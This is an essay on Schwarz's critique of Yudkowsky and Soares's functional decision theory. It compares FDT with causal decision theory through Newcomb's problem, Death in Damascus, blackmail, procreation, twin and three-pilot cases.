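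In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post based on his referee's report, Schwarz denies that CDT supposes this. He says that when we ask what would happen if you took one box, we consider a case in which your decision function outputs one-boxing, not one in which it outputs two-boxing and you do something else. For Andy, we could suppose that a stray particle hits his computer at eight and he takes one box. The copy's choice stays the same and no arithmetical truth changes, because Andy's computer is no longer performing the copy's computation. A contradiction arises only if we also suppose that both computers are working properly. Whether Andy's computer is working properly depends on what it does at eight, so CDT need not hold fixed that it is, just as it need not hold fixed that a forecast is accurate.

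Yudkowsky and Soares have a more troubling example, which builds on work by Ahmed. The man who met Death in Damascus values his life at $1,000,000, and Death predicts him perfectly. For $1, he can buy a random coin that Death cannot predict. If he lets the coin choose his city, he has an even chance of surviving. If he is evenly divided between Aleppo and Damascus, CDT already assigns each city a value of $500,000. Tossing the coin is worth $499,999, so if he follows CDT he turns it down and dies. FDT assigns each city a value of $0 and the coin a value of $499,999.

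Schwarz says most causal decision theorists would not agree that CDT gets this wrong. Still, the man's refusal is harder to accept than two-boxing, because the two-boxer is sure to collect an extra $1,000, while the man gives up a real chance of survival to save a dollar.

FDT also requires an impossible supposition, and this one is mathematical. If a fixed function returns "cooperate" for a certain input, it returns "defect" for that input in no possible world. An agent who follows FDT has to suppose each output in turn, and one of them is as impossible as a different answer to 6288 + 1048. A wrong forecast, by comparison, is usually logically possible. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account of these impossible suppositions, and call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT.

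They defend this by arguing that people manage to reason this way. Mathematicians can work out what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, though they may be reasoning about an impossibility. Yudkowsky had similarly argued that people could reason coherently about Fermat's last theorem being false before anyone proved it. An agent who hasn't finished deliberating doesn't know what her procedure will return, so either output is possible as far as she knows.

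That works only while she doesn't know what her procedure will return. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, an agent called Fiona is almost certain that her procedure returns "one box", since she can follow the argument for it. Someone might suggest that she should now take both boxes, since the opaque one is almost certainly full. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she must still imagine her procedure returning "two boxes", much as we might imagine elliptic curves behaving differently if Fermat's theorem were false. The supposition then rests on something other than her ignorance, and they have no theory of what that is. Formally, they avoid the problem by giving her the graph G, whose arrows specify what changes with the output. They describe how to work out those arrows as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

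One of Schwarz's three worries about how to fill the gap is the familiar problem that anything follows from an impossible supposition. If FDT recommended two-boxing, it would follow both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars.

He also doubts that credences revised in this way would still obey the laws of probability. The agent presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, which entails that the algorithm does not produce the supposed output, yet she now gives probability 1 to the claim that it does. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Joyce's mathematical foundation for expected utility carries over to FDT, but Joyce's theorem requires credences to stay coherent under supposition.

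Finally, a claim about a function applies whenever anyone uses it. Suppose FDT returns one answer in this problem and another in a different problem. If we cannot change the first answer while keeping the second, the agent might choose an act here because of the benefits of a different act in the other problem.

### An ordinary supposition about oneself

According to Schwarz, the agent can suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box in this problem" and need not suppose a mathematical falsehood. This supposition is contingent because some possible agents are of that kind. A predictor who studied such an agent would have filled the box. Schwarz notes that Justin Fisher and David Gauthier had already proposed similar theories.

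Yudkowsky and Soares reject a similar proposal, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They argue that the predictor studied her actual function, so she would still have to imagine the predictor treating that function as though it behaved differently. This objection seems to fail against Schwarz's version of the proposal for Newcomb's problem. If she had been a different kind of agent all along, the predictor would have studied that agent and forecast her choice correctly, without any change to mathematics.

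Their objection applies better to twins with no common history. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two species that independently arrive at the same decision theory. If a member of one species had been a different kind of agent, her distant counterpart would have stayed the same. To suppose that the counterpart changes too, she has to suppose something about the reasoning they share. An ordinary supposition is therefore enough when the predictor has examined the agent, and the advantage of FDT's impossible supposition is that it also covers twins with no connection to each other.

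### Blackmail and procreation

Schwarz also thinks FDT gives bad advice. In one of his cases, you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for $1. You will never be in such a situation again. FDT can recommend refusing, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz replies that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table", since you are already being blackmailed.

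A commenter replied that FDT does recommend paying if the blackmailer is fallible and the demand is small enough. Suppose that exposure would cost $1,000,000, that people who pay always receive the letter, and that people who refuse receive it only when the blackmailer misjudges them, with probability e. Under FDT, paying a $1 demand costs $1 and refusing costs an expected $1,000,000e, so the agent should refuse only if e is below one in a million. The commenter is right that the size of the demand matters, but if the blackmailer is reliable enough, an agent who follows FDT will still accept ruin to save a dollar after receiving the letter, as in Schwarz's example.

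Another reply is that some of these situations could never arise. If the blackmailer is perfect, nobody who would refuse ever gets a letter, and if the predictor is perfect, nobody who takes both transparent boxes ever sees the million. Schwarz says he meant his cases to involve predictors who sometimes err. The reply also creates a problem for FDT, which tells Fiona what to do with a letter that a perfect blackmailer would never send her. If we ignore impossible situations, we must also ignore that instruction, even though it is the reason she never receives the letter.

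In Schwarz's other case, having children would make your life miserable, but you have reason to believe your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you would probably not exist. You would rather exist miserably than not at all, so FDT recommends having children. You then end up worse off than someone who follows CDT.

Commenters objected that the father cannot have faced quite the same choice, because his own existence depended on his father's choice, and so on back to an ancestor for whom the argument fails. Schwarz replied that you need only have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice. This keeps the example consistent, but it is still unclear what FDT would recommend, because without an account of the supposition, nobody can calculate how likely you would be to exist.

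Schwarz grants that selfish people who follow FDT may do better over a lifetime than selfish people who follow CDT, and that an engineer might take this into account when designing an agent. But the engineer could instead change what the agent cares about. Suppose each psychological twin valued the other's money as much as her own. If the other cooperated, cooperating would be worth $2,000,000 and defecting $1,001,000. If the other defected, cooperating would be worth $1,001,000 and defecting $2,000. CDT would then recommend cooperating, since it is worth more either way. Schwarz admits that this agent would still take both of Newcomb's boxes.

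### Whether one twin controls the other

The case of the twins is the strongest argument against CDT when they are deterministic programs with exactly the same inputs. If each has a whiteboard and one wants a word to appear on the other's board, she only has to write it on her own. She can't make the boards differ, even if someone offers her a fortune to do it. This naturally suggests that she controls both boards. If she does, she can give herself a million dollars by cooperating, and defecting would be absurd.

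A causal decision theorist can explain this impression with Gallow's illusion of control. As one twin writes, she learns what is on the other board, so she controls what it is rational for her to believe about it. But the program and the inputs produce the writing on both boards, and neither twin's hand moves the other's. Any reason one twin has to say that she moves the other's hand is also available to the other twin, whereas we normally expect control to run in one direction.

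This diagnosis explains why she would feel in control even if she were not, but it doesn't show that only causal control should matter to her. In the gene case, the evidence comes from something that doesn't respond to her reasons, whereas her twin acts on the same reasons she is weighing. A causal decision theorist must say this difference is irrelevant, and Schwarz does say that a twin should defect.

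Schwarz is less comfortable with a case that grew out of the comments on his post. Three pilots with the same information control a plane by majority vote, choosing whether to continue or divert to the nearest airport. There is a tiny chance that cosmic rays have damaged one of them, in which case it would be better to divert. A pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, which would be a sign of damage, so under CDT each pilot seems to do best by voting to divert. Three undamaged pilots who reason like this will never reach their destination. Schwarz calls the result perplexing at first glance, and notes that this Newcomb-like problem would be relatively easy to set up. Each pilot votes to divert only because the other two might disagree, whereas the two-boxer's extra $1,000 doesn't depend on any chance of a mismatch between prediction and choice.
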